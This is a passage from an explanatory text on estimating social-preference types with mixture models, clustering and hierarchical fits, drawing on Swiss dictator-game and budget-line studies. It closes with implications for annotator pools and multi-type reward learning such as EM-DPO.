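Step 2 applies Bayes' rule. Suppose someone from the 70/30 population picks (6, 6) over (6, 12) once. An inequity-averse person would do this with probability 0.953 and a surplus maximiser with probability 0.047. Multiplying these by the types' population shares, 0.30 and 0.70, gives 0.286 and 0.033, so the probability that she is inequity-averse is 0.286 / 0.319, or 0.90. If she picks (6, 6) again, the probability rises to 0.99. If she picks (6, 12) instead, the two choices cancel and it returns to 0.30.

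The next table shows the algorithm's progress when each person in a very large group from this population answers the question three times. Of these people, 60.5% always pick (6, 12), 9.2% pick it twice, 4.3% once and 25.9% never. The analyst fixes lambda at 1 and starts with equal shares and alphas of 0.2 and −0.2.

| Round | Share of first type | Its alpha | Alpha of second type |
|---|---|---|---|
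| Start | 50.0% | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 67.7% | 0.47 | −0.32 |
| 2 | 68.8% | 0.52 | −0.43 |
| 3 | 69.5% | 0.51 | −0.47 |
| 4 | 69.8% | 0.50 | −0.49 |

In the first round, someone who always picked (6, 12) gets a 0.97 probability of belonging to the first type, and someone who picked it twice gets 0.77. These rough guesses already move the share most of the way to 70%.

The start values must differ between types. If both types start with the same alpha, every person is equally likely to be in either, so both refits return the pooled alpha of 0.126 and further iterations change nothing. Swapping the two start values gives the same estimates with the type labels swapped. Anyone comparing two fits should therefore match types by their parameters rather than by their order.

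Restarts matter because the likelihood can have several peaks. Bruhin and colleagues ran an EM-type algorithm and then maximised the likelihood directly. Breitmoser began with a global search, refined the result with two local methods, and repeated this from different starting values. If only one restart in fifty reaches the highest log-likelihood found, there may well be a better fit that all fifty missed.

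### Choosing the number of types

Adding a type never lowers the best achievable log-likelihood, so fit alone cannot settle K. As Bruhin and colleagues explain, no test for the number of types has a test statistic with a known distribution. The usual substitutes penalise extra parameters:

AIC = 2 × parameters − 2 × log-likelihood

BIC = ln(sample size) × parameters − 2 × log-likelihood

Lower values of the AIC (Akaike information criterion) and the BIC (Bayesian information criterion) are better. In mixtures, the AIC tends to pick too many types. The BIC finds the right number in large enough samples under suitable conditions, but it did poorly in the simulations that Bruhin and colleagues cite. Breitmoser notes that it also tends to pick too many. Neither formula penalises types that overlap so much that nobody clearly belongs to one of them.

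Entropy measures that overlap. If τ_ik is the probability that person i belongs to type k, the total entropy is:

E(K) = −Σ_i Σ_k τ_ik × ln(τ_ik)

In the 70/30 population, the person who picked (6, 6) once adds 0.33 to the total, and after picking it twice she adds only 0.035. The most that anyone can add with two types is 0.69, when both are equally likely. The normalised entropy criterion (NEC) divides total entropy by the improvement in fit over a single type, where L(K) is the log-likelihood with K types:

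NEC(K) = E(K) / (L(K) − L(1))

The analyst picks the K with the lowest value. In Bruhin and colleagues' data, this was three in both sessions, which they ran three months apart. In the first session, adding a second type raised the log-likelihood by 552, and adding a third raised it by another 719. This pattern is unusual and suggests that a model with two types misses something important.

The NEC is undefined for K = 1 because both the entropy and the improvement are zero. Bruhin and colleagues therefore first looked for behaviour that the pooled fit could not explain. Their pooled estimates of alpha and beta were both positive, which implies that people would lower the other person's payoff only by mistake, but up to 20% did so at some prices. Breitmoser's alternative criterion, ICL-BIC, adds the entropy to half the BIC, so it also works for one type.

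**Stability over time.** If the types are real, they should reappear when the same people answer again. With three types, Bruhin and colleagues found no significant change in the shares, alphas or betas between sessions. Choice sensitivity did change, and a joint test of all the preference parameters and shares rejected stability unless positive reciprocity was left out. With two or four types, most of the parameters changed significantly. Individual classifications were less stable than the types. 76% of people were assigned to the same type both times, but only 9 of the 19 first classified as behindness-averse were classified that way again.

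### Types defined in advance

An analyst can instead specify the types beforehand, for example a selfish type with both weights at zero, and estimate only the shares and any free parameters. This needs less data, and the results can be related directly to existing theories, but it cannot find a type the analyst left out. Bruhin and colleagues point out that earlier mixture studies assumed a selfish type and often ruled out behindness aversion, so people who would help others only at a low price were probably classified as selfish.

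Echeverry, Figueroa and Polanía-Reyes (2023), in *Structural Identification of Social Preferences*, defend predefining types because types inferred from the data alone often match no theory, which makes them hard to use for predictions in other settings. They studied Colombian villagers who repeatedly chose how much to take from a shared resource, and defined four types: self-regarding, altruistic, reciprocating and inequity-averse. They fitted a latent class logit, a finite mixture model in which traits such as education can affect a person's probability of belonging to each type.

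Four unconstrained types fit the same choices much better, with a BIC of 14,855 against 15,639. The BIC's weakness at counting types matters less here, because both models have four. The type labels are also imprecise. The "altruists" had negative estimated weights on both their own payoff and other people's, so their altruism parameter, which is the ratio of the two, is positive. Echeverry and colleagues interpret this as concern for social efficiency, which may be right but isn't what most readers would expect "altruist" to mean.

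When types are estimated from the data rather than defined in advance, the analyst names them after seeing the estimates, so a group with an alpha of 0.06 could be called "moderately altruistic" in one paper and "nearly selfish" in another. Fitting both versions is a useful check. If a type estimated freely is close to a predefined one, that supports the theory, because the estimates could have come out differently.

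### Clustering the raw choices

Fehr and colleagues avoid choosing a utility function at this stage. Their participants picked one of seven allocations on each of 12 budget lines. Each choice gets a number from 0 (the least for oneself) to 1 (the most), so a person becomes a point with 12 coordinates. Fehr and colleagues group these points with Dirichlet-process means, an algorithm that Kulis and Jordan introduced in 2012. It reduces

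Σ (squared distance from each person to her cluster's centre) + penalty × number of clusters

The algorithm begins with one cluster centred on the average person. It then goes through the people one by one, and anyone whose squared distance to every centre exceeds the penalty becomes the centre of a new cluster. Everyone else joins the nearest cluster. The algorithm recalculates the centres and repeats the process until nobody changes cluster. A lower penalty therefore produces more clusters.

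Across four Swiss data sets, adding a third cluster reduced the average squared distance by 0.12 to 0.24, and adding a fourth reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. For comparison, someone who is one allocation away from the centre on every line has a squared distance of 0.33. In three of the data sets, the fourth cluster contained less than 2% of people, and their choices were hard to interpret. In the remaining data set, it split the inequality-averse cluster in two.

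The method makes assumptions even though it needs no model of errors. It counts a one-step difference equally on every budget line, whatever that step costs, and it puts each person in one cluster even when she is almost halfway between two. Noise can also push people towards a particular cluster. The equal split is in the middle of each line, so someone who clicks at random has an expected squared distance of about 1.3 from a person who always splits equally, but 4.3 from one who always takes the most. Random clickers would therefore tend to end up in the inequality-averse cluster. Random clicking cannot explain the whole cluster, though, because Fehr and colleagues' plots of each person's most common choice show a dense clump exactly at the equal split.

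This kind of clustering suits experiments in which everyone answers the same questions on a graded scale, but not chatbot comparisons, where each annotator sees different pairs. Predicting choices on new budget lines still requires a utility function, which Fehr and colleagues fitted to each cluster afterwards.

### A continuum of preferences

A random-coefficients model replaces the sum over types with an average over a continuous distribution of weights. To calculate L_i, a computer draws many values of alpha, beta and lambda from the distribution, computes the probability of the person's choices under each draw, and averages these probabilities. The analyst estimates the distribution's mean and spread rather than a list of types.

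The model works with a few answers per person and suits a population that varies smoothly. Its weakness is that it assumes a shape for the distribution, usually a normal one. A normal distribution with the 70/30 population's true mean of 0.2 and standard deviation of 0.46 puts a third of people between 0 and 0.4, but nobody in that population falls in that range.

A hierarchical Bayesian model also estimates each individual's preferences, by combining her answers with the population distribution estimated from the whole sample. The fewer or less consistent her answers are, the closer her estimate moves to the population average. Suppose the population's alphas have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and one person's own answers suggest −0.5 with a standard error of 0.3. The combined estimate is about −0.02. This is sensible if she is probably a typical person who made mistakes,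 but if she belongs to a small group who really do dislike being behind, it hides most of that dislike. The analyst can reduce the problem by modelling the population as a mixture of several normal distributions, which allows both separate types and variation within them.

### One estimate per person

Fitting each person separately requires no assumption about the population, but it needs many answers from each person. In the three-answer example above, 86% of people gave the same answer every time, so with lambda fixed at 1, their best-fitting alpha is infinite. The mixture avoids this problem because it uses other people's answers to estimate how extreme a type can be.

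Even long experiments only partly solve the problem. In Bruhin and colleagues' first session, where each person made 117 choices, the individual estimates of lambda had a mean of 0.168 and a median of 0.035, compared with a pooled estimate of 0.016. Part of the gap is real, because a pooled fit counts disagreement between people as noise. But individual fits also overstate precision when a person's answers happen to be consistent by chance. In the team's simulations, individual estimates were strongly biased when a person's errors carried over from one choice to the next, while the pooled estimates were not.

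Estimating each person's preferences separately makes most sense when each person answers dozens of varied questions and the analyst needs to know about that individual. More typically, each person gives two to twenty answers, and the choice is usually between a mixture and a random-coefficients model. A mixture is better if people form separate groups, while a random-coefficients model suits preferences that vary continuously. Nobody knows in advance which is the case, so it is worth fitting both and comparing how well they predict held-out answers.

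### How the error model changes the number of types

Breitmoser showed that the number of types depends on how the analyst thinks people make mistakes. He refitted the choices from Andreoni and Miller's token-passing experiment with several models, each allowing up to seven types. Four of the models used the same constant-elasticity utility function and differed in where the noise came from:

- **Random behaviour:** a person works out her best choice, then misses it by some number of tokens.
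- **Random taste:** her weight on the other person's payoff varies from one decision to the next.
- **Random utility:** she misjudges the utility of each option independently, which gives the logistic rule.
- **Ordered random utility:** she misjudges each option, but makes similar errors about neighbouring options.

He chose the number of types using ICL-BIC on all the data. He then tested the types by fitting each model to six of each person's eight decisions and predicting the other two, repeating this with different pairs until he had predicted all eight. The third column gives the smallest number of types for which adding one more did not significantly improve the predictions.

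| Error model | Types, all data | Types that survive prediction | Log-likelihood of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random behaviour | 6 | 4 | −2,917 |
| Random taste | 6 | 5 | −2,907 |
| Random utility | 7 | 7 | −3,113 |
| Ordered random utility | 7 | 7 | −2,820 |

(The log-likelihoods are for the number of types that survived, and higher is better.)

The random-behaviour model lost types because it gives a person the same spread of errors at every price. When passing a token is expensive, people lose more by missing the best choice, and their choices vary less. The model had assigned 42% of the subjects to types that differed partly in how much choices scattered, and these types became indistinguishable on new prices. The random-taste model failed on people who try, imprecisely, to maximise the smaller of the two payoffs. Changing the weight such a person puts on the other's payoff doesn't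 change her best choice, so the model cannot explain why her choices vary.

All three of the better-fitting models classified about 24% of people as strictly selfish and about 15% as strictly maximising the smaller payoff, with no mistakes in either group. They classified everyone else differently. A type is therefore more credible when it also appears under a different error model, and the number of types alone is weak evidence. Plain random utility kept all seven of its types but predicted worse than models with four or five, so a stable number of types does not mean that the model is right.

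### Recognising a false type

People who click at random can form their own type. If each type has its own lambda, theirs is near zero and their alpha has a huge standard error. If the analyst uses one lambda for everyone, random clickers are harder to spot. They split evenly between (6, 6) and (6, 12), so they look selfish on that question, but they also choose (5, 6) over (6, 12) half the time, which a selfish person would rarely do. The analyst can account for them by adding a type with lambda fixed at zero.

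The behindness-averse type in Bruhin and colleagues' data needs this check more than the other types do. In the first session, its lambda was a quarter of the moderate altruists', and fewer than half its members stayed in the type in the second session. But its alpha was negative in both sessions, by 3.4 and 4.5 standard errors. Random clicking would not keep producing the same sign. The three types also stayed much the same when the team put back the 14 very inconsistent subjects they had dropped.

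Differences in sensitivity (lambda) can be mistaken for differences in preference (alpha). Suppose everyone has an alpha of 0.25, but half the people have a lambda of 2 and the other half 0.4. An analyst who fixes lambda at 1 and asks only about (6, 6) and (6, 12) will find two types, with alphas of 0.5 and 0.1. The analyst can detect the mistake by asking a question where helping the other person costs the chooser something. Offered a move from (20, 20) to (17, 26), the half with a lambda of 2 accept 18% of the time, while real surplus maximisers with a lambda of 1 would accept 82% of the time. If the analyst estimates lambda for each type and asks about several prices, the two types will have the same alpha.

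Bland fits a model with three predefined types to the choices of 142 people in an experiment by Andreoni and Vesterlund. With one lambda for everyone, 98% of men appeared to care only about the smaller payoff. With a separate lambda for each person, 24% did. Bland suspects that the shared lambda caused the 98% figure, but it looks more like a coding error. Fitting men and women separately should leave the total log-likelihood about the same. Here it went from roughly −2,335 for the whole sample to −179 for the two groups combined, as if the separate fits had used only a fraction of the choices. The whole-sample estimates are a fairer comparison, and they still differ enough to matter. Giving each person a separate lambda raised the selfish share from 45% to 53% and lowered the share who care only about the smaller payoff from 39% to 33%.

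**The wrong utility function can produce false types.** Suppose everyone has the constant-elasticity function with a at 0.5 and r at −1, so that each extra dollar for the other person counts for less. Someone choosing between (6, 6) and (6, 8) then acts as if her alpha were 0.43, and between (6, 6) and (6, 18) as if it were 0.25. If half the people see only small gifts and the rest only large ones, a mixture of two-weight functions will split them into two types, and the questions a person saw will predict her type. Giving everyone the same questions removes this pattern, and comparing predicted with actual choices at each gift size shows whether the function needs more curvature. In Bruhin and colleagues' simulations, fitting linear weights to people with curved preferences biased the estimates only slightly unless the curvature was strong.

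When a model has too few types, it groups a small minority with whichever larger type fits them least badly. In Bruhin and colleagues' two-type fit, both types had positive alphas, so neither represented the behindness-averse people. Judging by the shares, these people were grouped with the strong altruists in the first session and the moderate altruists in the second, which would explain why the two-type estimates were so unstable. Including them also lowered the strong altruists' alpha from 0.16 to 0.09 and lambda from 0.018 to 0.012 in the first session. Fehr and colleagues' two-cluster fit similarly merged the selfish with the inequality-averse in one data set and with the altruists in another. To find an absorbed minority, the analyst can list the choices that every fitted type would make only by mistake. If the same few people made most of those choices, they probably weren't mistakes.

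Clean assignment does not prove that types are separate, because with enough answers per person the model will assign almost anyone to one type with near certainty. Suppose alpha varies continuously across people, and the analyst fits two equally common types with alphas of 0 and 0.4. Someone whose alpha is 0.3 belongs to neither. If she picks (6, 12) over (6, 6) in 34 of 40 questions, about as often as her alpha implies, the odds that she belongs to the second type are 19,000 to 1. When most assignments are this certain, entropy is close to zero and the NEC looks excellent.

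New answers from the same people provide a better test. If a type is real, two people in it should disagree about as often as one person changes her answer when asked the same question twice. The analyst can also fit a random-coefficients model, use it to simulate a population with no types, and fit the mixture to the simulated choices. If this produces types as clean and stable as the original ones, the original ones are not evidence of separate groups.

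## One utility, a few types or one per person: the experimental evidence

Two Swiss experiments each fitted the same people's choices in three ways: with one utility function for everyone, with three types, and with one function per person. In both, three types predicted new choices about as well as individual estimates did. But the types differed between the experiments. Among students, they were two kinds of altruist and a small behindness-averse group. In the general population, they were inequity-averse, altruistic and selfish people. Much of this difference seems to come from who took part and which prices they faced.

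### Students in Zurich

Bruhin and colleagues recruited students from the University of Zurich and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology. Of these, 174 answered the same 117 questions in February and again in May 2010. The estimates use the 160 whose answers were consistent enough to fit.

Of the 117 questions, 39 were dictator games. In 13 of these, the chooser received less than the other person under both options. In another 13 she received more under both, and in the last 13 she received more under one option and less under the other. The price of changing the other person's payoff varied within each set.

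The remaining 78 questions repeated the same choices after a kind or an unkind move by the other person. In one kind version, the other person could have imposed (550, 530) but let the chooser pick between (1050, 270) and (690, 390), both better for her and worse for the other person. In one unkind version, the other person passed up (590, 880) and made her pick between (450, 1020) and (210, 720). Any difference from her answer in the plain dictator game measures reciprocity.

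The pooled fit describes a mild altruist. The weight on the other person's payoff was 0.083 in February and 0.098 in May when behind (alpha), and 0.261 and 0.245 when ahead (beta). Someone with these weights would pay about 33 cents to raise the other's payoff by a dollar when ahead and about 10 cents when behind. Reciprocity was weaker. In February, kind treatment added 0.07 to both weights and unkind treatment subtracted 0.04.

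This model's predicted shares nearly match the actual ones. At some prices, though, up to 20% of the students paid to lower the other person's payoff, and the model treats those choices as noise. If they were noise, everyone would make them now and then. The two altruistic types almost never did, while a substantial share of the behindness-averse type did.

The next table shows the three types, with February's estimates first and May's second. The amounts in the last column use the February weights.

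| Type | Share | Alpha | Beta | What a member would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 41%, 36% | 0.16, 0.19 | 0.46, 0.49 | 86 cents to give a dollar when ahead, 19 cents when behind |
| Moderately altruistic | 47%, 54% | 0.07, 0.06 | 0.13, 0.10 | 15 cents to give a dollar when ahead, 7 cents when behind |
| Behindness-averse | 12%, 10% | −0.44, −0.33 | −0.15, −0.05 | 30 cents to take away a dollar when behind |

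Bruhin and colleagues put the last figure at 78 cents, but this looks like a slip. With an alpha of −0.437, a person's own payoff has a weight of 1.437, so she will pay at most 0.437 / 1.437, or 30 cents. The 78 cents comes from dividing by 1 − 0.437 instead. The behindness-averse type's beta does not differ significantly from zero in either session.

None of the three types is a surplus maximiser. Strong altruists come close when they are ahead, valuing the other person's payoff almost as much as their own, but when behind they value it only about a fifth as much. They are also the only type that clearly rewards kindness. After the other person has been kind to them, the most they would pay to give that person a dollar rises from 86 cents to $1.59 if they are ahead, and from 19 to 45 cents if they are behind.

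The pooled fit also seems to overstate the average alpha. Weighting each type's alpha by its share gives an average of 0.04 in February and 0.07 in May, against pooled values of 0.08 and 0.10. The means of the individual estimates are lower still, at 0.02 and 0.05. The behindness-averse type's alpha is imprecisely estimated, so the true gap could be smaller, but the pooled value is higher in both sessions. A developer who used the pooled fit as the population's average utility would therefore overstate how much these students care about people who are better off than they are.

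A group of one in ten can matter more than its size suggests. Bruhin and colleagues point out that in bargaining, a minority who reject unfair offers can give selfish people a reason to make fair ones. Someone using the pooled fit to predict bargaining would miss this effect, because the pooled fit includes nobody who pays to make a richer person poorer.

### Predicting the same students in other games

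Three types fit the original choices better than one, but adding parameters always improves the fit. Predicting what the same students do in games not used in the estimation is a harder test. In May, Bruhin and colleagues added ten trust games and two games of reward and punishment.

In a trust game, another person either settles for 600 each or trusts the student. A trusted student can keep everything, which gives the student 1200 and the other person nothing, or repay the trust, which gives the other person 900 and leaves the student with 1200 minus a cost between 0 and 900. The May weights, including those for reciprocity, imply that strong altruists should repay at any cost up to about 880 and moderate altruists only up to about 90. Behindness-averse people should repay only by mistake, because they put no positive weight on the payoff of someone poorer.

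In the other two games, the student sees a kind or an unkind move and can then spend up to 30 points to raise or lower the other person's payoff by ten times as much. A student will reward only if their weight on the other person's payoff is above 0.09, and punish only if it is below −0.11.

The table shows how much of the variation in students' behaviour different sets of predictors explained.

| Predictors | Trust games | Reward and punishment |
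|---|---|---|
| Personality, ability and demographics | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| The same, plus predictions from three types | 34.9% | 26.7% |
| The same, plus predictions from individual estimates | 34.3% | 25.1% |
| The same, plus both kinds of prediction | 37.4% | 30.2% |

The type predictions use 12 preference parameters and are very slightly more accurate than the individual predictions, which use 640. This is probably because the individual estimates fit some of the noise in each person's choices as well as her preferences. Adding the individual estimates to the types still explains another 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points, so people of the same type do differ, but not by enough to matter much for these predictions.

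The increase from 5.9% to 34.9% overstates what types contribute. A student's age and personality are the same in all ten trust games, so they cannot explain why she repays trust when it costs 100 but not when it costs 800. The type predictions take this cost into account, but so would predictions from the pooled fit, which Bruhin and colleagues left out of this comparison. These results are good evidence that three types can replace individual estimates, but weaker evidence that one utility function would have failed.

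The behindness-averse students often repaid trust when the cost was low or moderate, about as often as the moderate altruists did. Both groups repaid more than their estimated weights implied. In the reward and punishment games, the behindness-averse students punished more than anyone else, as predicted, but only after unkind moves, whereas their weights implied that they would also punish kind ones. Both altruistic types also punished unkind moves, which the model had not predicted.

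Bruhin and colleagues suspect that kindness and hostility are more obvious in these games than in the reciprocity questions. Trusting someone is plainly kind, and taking (300, 900) when (600, 600) was available is plainly greedy. If so, the estimated weights describe behaviour towards a stranger who has done nothing notable, and would need an extra term for how kind an action seems. Another reason for caution is that the behindness-averse type had only 16 members in May and its membership was unstable.

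### The general population

Fehr and colleagues collected similar data from 1,731 people who broadly represent French- and German-speaking Switzerland. Some took part only in 2017, some only in 2020, and 467 in both years, which gives four data sets. Everyone chose from the same 12 budget lines, each with seven allocations and the equal split in the middle. On some lines people could pay to raise the other person's payoff, and on others they could pay to lower it.

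The clustering algorithm found the same three groups in every data set:

| Data set | People | Inequity-averse | Altruistic | Mostly selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both years, 2017 answers | 467 | 48% | 42% | 10% |
| Both years, 2020 answers | 467 | 45% | 39% | 16% |
| 2017 only | 348 | 54% | 30% | 17% |
| 2020 only | 916 | 46% | 30% | 24% |

People in the inequity-averse group mostly chose the equal split, whether this meant paying to help a poorer person or paying to take money from a richer one. The altruistic group paid to help others but not to take money from them. The selfish group mostly chose whatever gave them the most money.

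Fehr and colleagues call these shares strikingly stable. The order of the groups is stable, but the selfish share among the same 467 people rose from 10% to 16% in three years. Shares can also stay stable while individuals switch types in both directions, as some of the Zurich students did within three months.

When the algorithm could form only two groups, it merged different types in different data sets. In the 2017 answers of people who took part twice, it put 219 inequity-averse people and 42 selfish ones in one group. In the same people's 2020 answers, it grouped the selfish with the altruists instead. Among people who took part only in 2017, it grouped the inequity-averse with the altruists, and that group made up 83% of the sample. An analyst who fitted a two-type model to one of these data sets would therefore have drawn a conclusion that the next data set contradicted, even though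 the three underlying groups had barely changed.

### Predicting choices on new budget lines

Fehr and colleagues next used choices on the 12 budget lines to estimate envy and guilt (the penalties for being behind and ahead in Fehr and Schmidt's utility function), letting each be positive or negative. They estimated one pair of values for everyone, one for each type and one for each person, then used these estimates to predict the same people's choices on other lines. The new lines lay entirely on one side of equality, so nobody could choose an equal split. An inequity-averse person who had always picked the middle option should now pick whichever end of the line is closer to equality.

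The table shows each model's hit rate, the share of choices it predicted exactly. It includes gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

| Data set | Pooled fit | Three types | One per person | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both years, 2017 answers | 65.3% | 72.7% | 70.3% | 32.5% |
| Both years, 2020 answers | 49.0% | 67.2% | 67.9% | 29.2% |
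| 2017 only | 63.7% | 71.5% | 69.5% | 28.9% |
| 2020 only | 51.1% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 27.9% |

Three types outperform a pooled fit every time, by 7 to 8 percentage points in 2017 and 15 to 18 in 2020. The Zurich study lacks this comparison. The test used 52 new lines in 2017 and fewer in 2020. The 467 people who took part in both years also show a small gap in the first and a large one in the second, so the difference probably has more to do with the questions than with the people. The loss from pooling therefore depends on how many of the questions divide the types, and one utility function is enough when everyone would choose the same option.

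The three-type and individual models are practically tied, with each ahead in two data sets. The individual model is hierarchical, so it pulls each person's estimates towards the population average rather than fitting each person separately. With only 12 choices per person, it would be surprising if individual estimates had done much better. The tie is more convincing because the result was about the same for the Zurich students, who each made 117 choices.

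Fehr and colleagues compare all these figures with the 14% that random choice among seven options would achieve, but that benchmark is too easy. Their utility function is linear on each side of equality, so on these lines it always predicts one of the two ends. It could have reached these hit rates only if at least two-thirds of people's choices were at an end. Picking one of the two ends at random would therefore have been right at least a third of the time.

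The boosted trees did worse than that coin toss, although they had reproduced 97% to more than 99% of the choices they trained on. Their inputs were the end points of each line and an identifier for each person, so a tree could learn that a certain person picks the fourth option, but not that she picks it because it is equal. On the new lines, the fourth option is a compromise between two unequal ends.

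Fehr and colleagues take this as support for economic theory over "theory-blind" machine learning. It does show that a model can fit nearly every recorded choice and still fail on new kinds of questions. But decision trees extrapolate poorly beyond their training data, and these trees did not have the gap between the two payoffs as an input. A fairer comparison would use a learning method that takes both each option's payoffs and the gap between them as inputs.

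Predicting a person's choices with a types model also requires knowing that person's type. Both studies predicted new choices by people whose earlier choices had revealed their type. For someone with no recorded choices, the three-type model gives only the probability of each type, such as a 46% chance of being inequity-averse.

### Why the studies find different types

The two studies differ in their participants, questions and statistical methods. Changing only the participants removed one of the types in a third study (Epper, Senn and Fehr, 2024). *Social Preferences Across Subject Pools* gave the same 12 budget lines to 815 members of the general population and 65 students from the two Zurich universities, and ran the same clustering algorithm on both groups.

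| Type | General population | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Inequity-averse | 50.8% | none |
| Altruistic | 34.4% | 40.9% |
| Mostly selfish | 14.8% | 54.5% |
| Other | none | 4.6% |

If students were like everyone else, 20 to 30 of them should have mostly chosen equality on both kinds of line, but only one did. This gap is too large for the small student sample to be a serious worry.

The students answered in a laboratory, while the others answered online, a year and a half earlier and at a higher exchange rate. Epper and colleagues argue that having an experimenter nearby should, if anything, make people more generous, yet the students were more selfish. However, people at home may pay less attention, and someone who always clicks the middle option will look perfectly inequity-averse on these lines.

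The hit rates reported by Fehr and colleagues limit how common careless clicking on the middle can be. Among people who took part twice, 48% were in the inequity-averse group based on their 2017 answers. If all of them had clicked the middle, a model that predicts only the ends could have been right at most 52% of the time, but the three-type model was right 73% of the time. Some careless clickers may still have inflated the group.

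Kerschbamer's equality equivalence test, which offers two options at a time and so has no middle option to click, also finds less inequity aversion among students than in the general population. Epper and colleagues collected nine data sets from this test. Between 7% and 12% of people were inequity-averse in the five student samples, compared with 23% to 68% in the four national ones. In Germany, 9% of students and about 65% of the general population were inequity-averse. *The Missing Type* (Epper, Senn and Fehr, 2024) describes the inequity-averse type as disappearing entirely among students, but given these other samples, a small minority is more likely.

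In the general population, people who are 50 years older have on average about 0.75 more envy and 0.7 more guilt. People with a university degree have about 0.45 less envy than those who left after compulsory school, and income makes no clear difference. Among 18- to 25-year-olds, students have about 0.6 less envy and 0.75 less guilt than non-students. These comparisons were made at one point in time, so we can't tell from them whether people become more inequity-averse as they age or whether older generations always were.

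The sizes of these effects are also somewhat doubtful. The average guilt among young non-students is above 1, which would mean they would throw away their own money just to be less far ahead. If someone always picks the equal split, any sufficiently large values of envy and guilt fit their choices, so the estimates for such people can come out too high. The students' average is more believable because it corresponds to a beta of 0.26, which matches the pooled beta that Bruhin and colleagues found at the same universities eight years earlier.

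### The missing selfish type

Bruhin and colleagues found no selfish type among Zurich students, but Epper and colleagues, who also studied Zurich students, assigned more than half of them to a selfish type. The choice of participants therefore cannot explain the difference.

The prices are a better explanation. One of the budget lines lets people give up 1 point to raise the other person's payoff by 2, which is worth doing only for someone with a weight above 0.33. The moderate altruists in the other study have weights of 0.06 to 0.13, so they would keep everything, as a selfish person does. Strong altruists have a beta above 0.33 and an alpha below 0.33. They would give until the payoffs were equal and would never give up points to lower the other's payoff, which is how the altruistic cluster behaves.

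The shares also match. Bruhin and colleagues found 36% to 41% strong altruists and 47% to 54% moderate ones. Epper and colleagues found 41% altruistic students and 55% selfish ones. The two studies probably found the same two groups of students, but Bruhin and colleagues called the larger group moderately altruistic and Epper and colleagues called it selfish. Asking the same students both sets of questions would settle this.

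Older experiments fit this explanation. In several that Bruhin and colleagues list, participants had fewer cheap ways to help others, and 44% to 54% of them were classified as selfish. The problem is clearest in Kerschbamer's data on 92 Austrian students, because two teams have classified the same answers. Bruhin and colleagues count about 62% of the students as strong or moderate altruists, while Epper and colleagues count 34% as altruistic and 49% as selfish. The test only places each person's weights within a range, and when that range includes both zero and small positive numbers, either "selfish" or "altruistic" is a correct label.

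The same doubt applies to the general population. Some of the 10% to 24% who look mostly selfish on Fehr and colleagues' budget lines might well help a stranger if the price of giving were low enough.

### Equal splits and statistical methods

Every dictator game in Bruhin and colleagues' study offered two unequal allocations, so a student who wanted equality could choose the less unequal one but never an equal split. They cite an experiment by Güth, Huck and Müller in which 71% of people proposing a division chose (10, 10) over (17, 3). When the fairer option instead gave the proposer 9 and the other person 11, only 33% chose it. An exactly equal split evidently appeals to people more than a nearly equal one, at least when the nearly equal one leaves the proposer slightly behind.

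The budget lines and the equality equivalence test always include an equal split, which could encourage people to choose it. But Epper and colleagues report that the distribution of types did not change when Krawczyk and Le Lec varied this feature of the test. The lack of equal splits in Zurich may therefore have hidden a few inequity-averse students, but there were probably not many, since they made up at most 12% of other student samples.

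Two broad Danish samples in the studies that Fehr and Charness tabulate give a rough idea of how much the measurement method matters. The equality equivalence test classified 23% of one sample as inequity-averse and 20% as selfish, while budget lines and clustering gave 37% and 33% for the other. These gaps of 13 to 14 points could also reflect differences between the samples. They are too large for a published share to be treated as exact, but much smaller than the gaps of 50 to 60 points between students and the general population in Switzerland and Germany.

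Pooled estimates vary just as much with the people and the task. Fehr and Charness describe a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), which combined 297 estimates from 41 articles. The average alpha was −0.43 and the average beta 0.34, so the average person in the pooled data is inequity-averse, unlike the mild altruist in the Zurich study. The average alpha was −0.27 in dictator experiments and −0.73 in games where players respond to each other, so part of what looks like envy in those games may be a reaction to an opponent.

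An average alpha of −0.27 could again come from a mixture of types. This is more plausible than everyone being mildly envious, because Fehr and colleagues find large inequity-averse and altruistic groups in the general population.

### What a narrow pool of annotators hides

Suppose a developer asks only students to choose between (6, 6) and (6, 12). If altruists take the second option, inequity-averse people take the first and everyone else splits evenly, Epper and colleagues' shares of each type imply that about 70% of students will choose (6, 12), close to the 69% that Charness and Rabin observed for a similar choice at Berkeley. The same calculation gives 42% for the general population. A reward model trained on the students' answers would therefore score (6, 12) higher, even though most of the public would choose (6, 6).

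Fitting types to the students' answers would not recover the missing group, because a mixture model can recover only the types present in its data. Fitting one utility per person would not help either, since it estimates utilities only for the people who took part. Collecting more comparisons from the same students would only make the existing estimates more precise.

If a type is underrepresented among the annotators, the developer can give its members more weight. Suppose 10% of 200 annotators are inequity-averse and the true share is 50%. Giving each of those 20 people nine times the weight of each other annotator raises their share to 50%, but the results are only about as reliable as if 72 annotators had been chosen in the right proportions. Weighting can't help if the pool contains nobody of that type.

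Matching annotators to the population by age and education would help only a little in representing every preference type. In Epper and colleagues' general sample, age, income, education and gender together explain 12% of the variation in envy and 8% of the variation in guilt. Among the Zurich students, neither demographics nor personality predicted a person's type. It would be safer to give annotators a short test of how they divide money, such as Kerschbamer's, and recruit until every type is well represented. This assumes that people who equalise money also judge an AI system's answers differently from other people, which none of these experiments tested.

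A pool can be narrow in other ways too. Fehr and Charness report that most economics and business students preferred a larger total to a more equal division, whereas students of other subjects and junior bank employees preferred the more equal division. A company that hired annotators mainly from business schools might conclude that people normally prefer the larger total.

The right population share for each type is also hard to know. The equality equivalence test classifies 23% of Danes, 42% of Americans and about two-thirds of Germans as inequity-averse. All 12 samples that Fehr and Charness tabulate come from Europe or the United States, so they are a poor guide to annotators or users elsewhere. Bruhin and colleagues cite evidence that members of higher castes in India are more often spiteful, while spiteful people were too rare to form their own group in either Swiss study. A developer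 with users in many countries would need to measure the types in each one.

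## Learning several reward functions for AI systems

A type is two or three numbers in a money game, but a whole reward model or language model for an AI system that writes text. Estimation works much as before, except that refitting a type now means training a neural network.

### One language model per type

Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue for three-option questions, also propose an algorithm called EM-DPO. It combines the EM algorithm with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way to train a language model on comparisons without first building a reward model. DPO relies on a mathematical fact about models trained to maximise reward with a penalty for drifting from their starting point. Up to a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt, the reward of an answer equals

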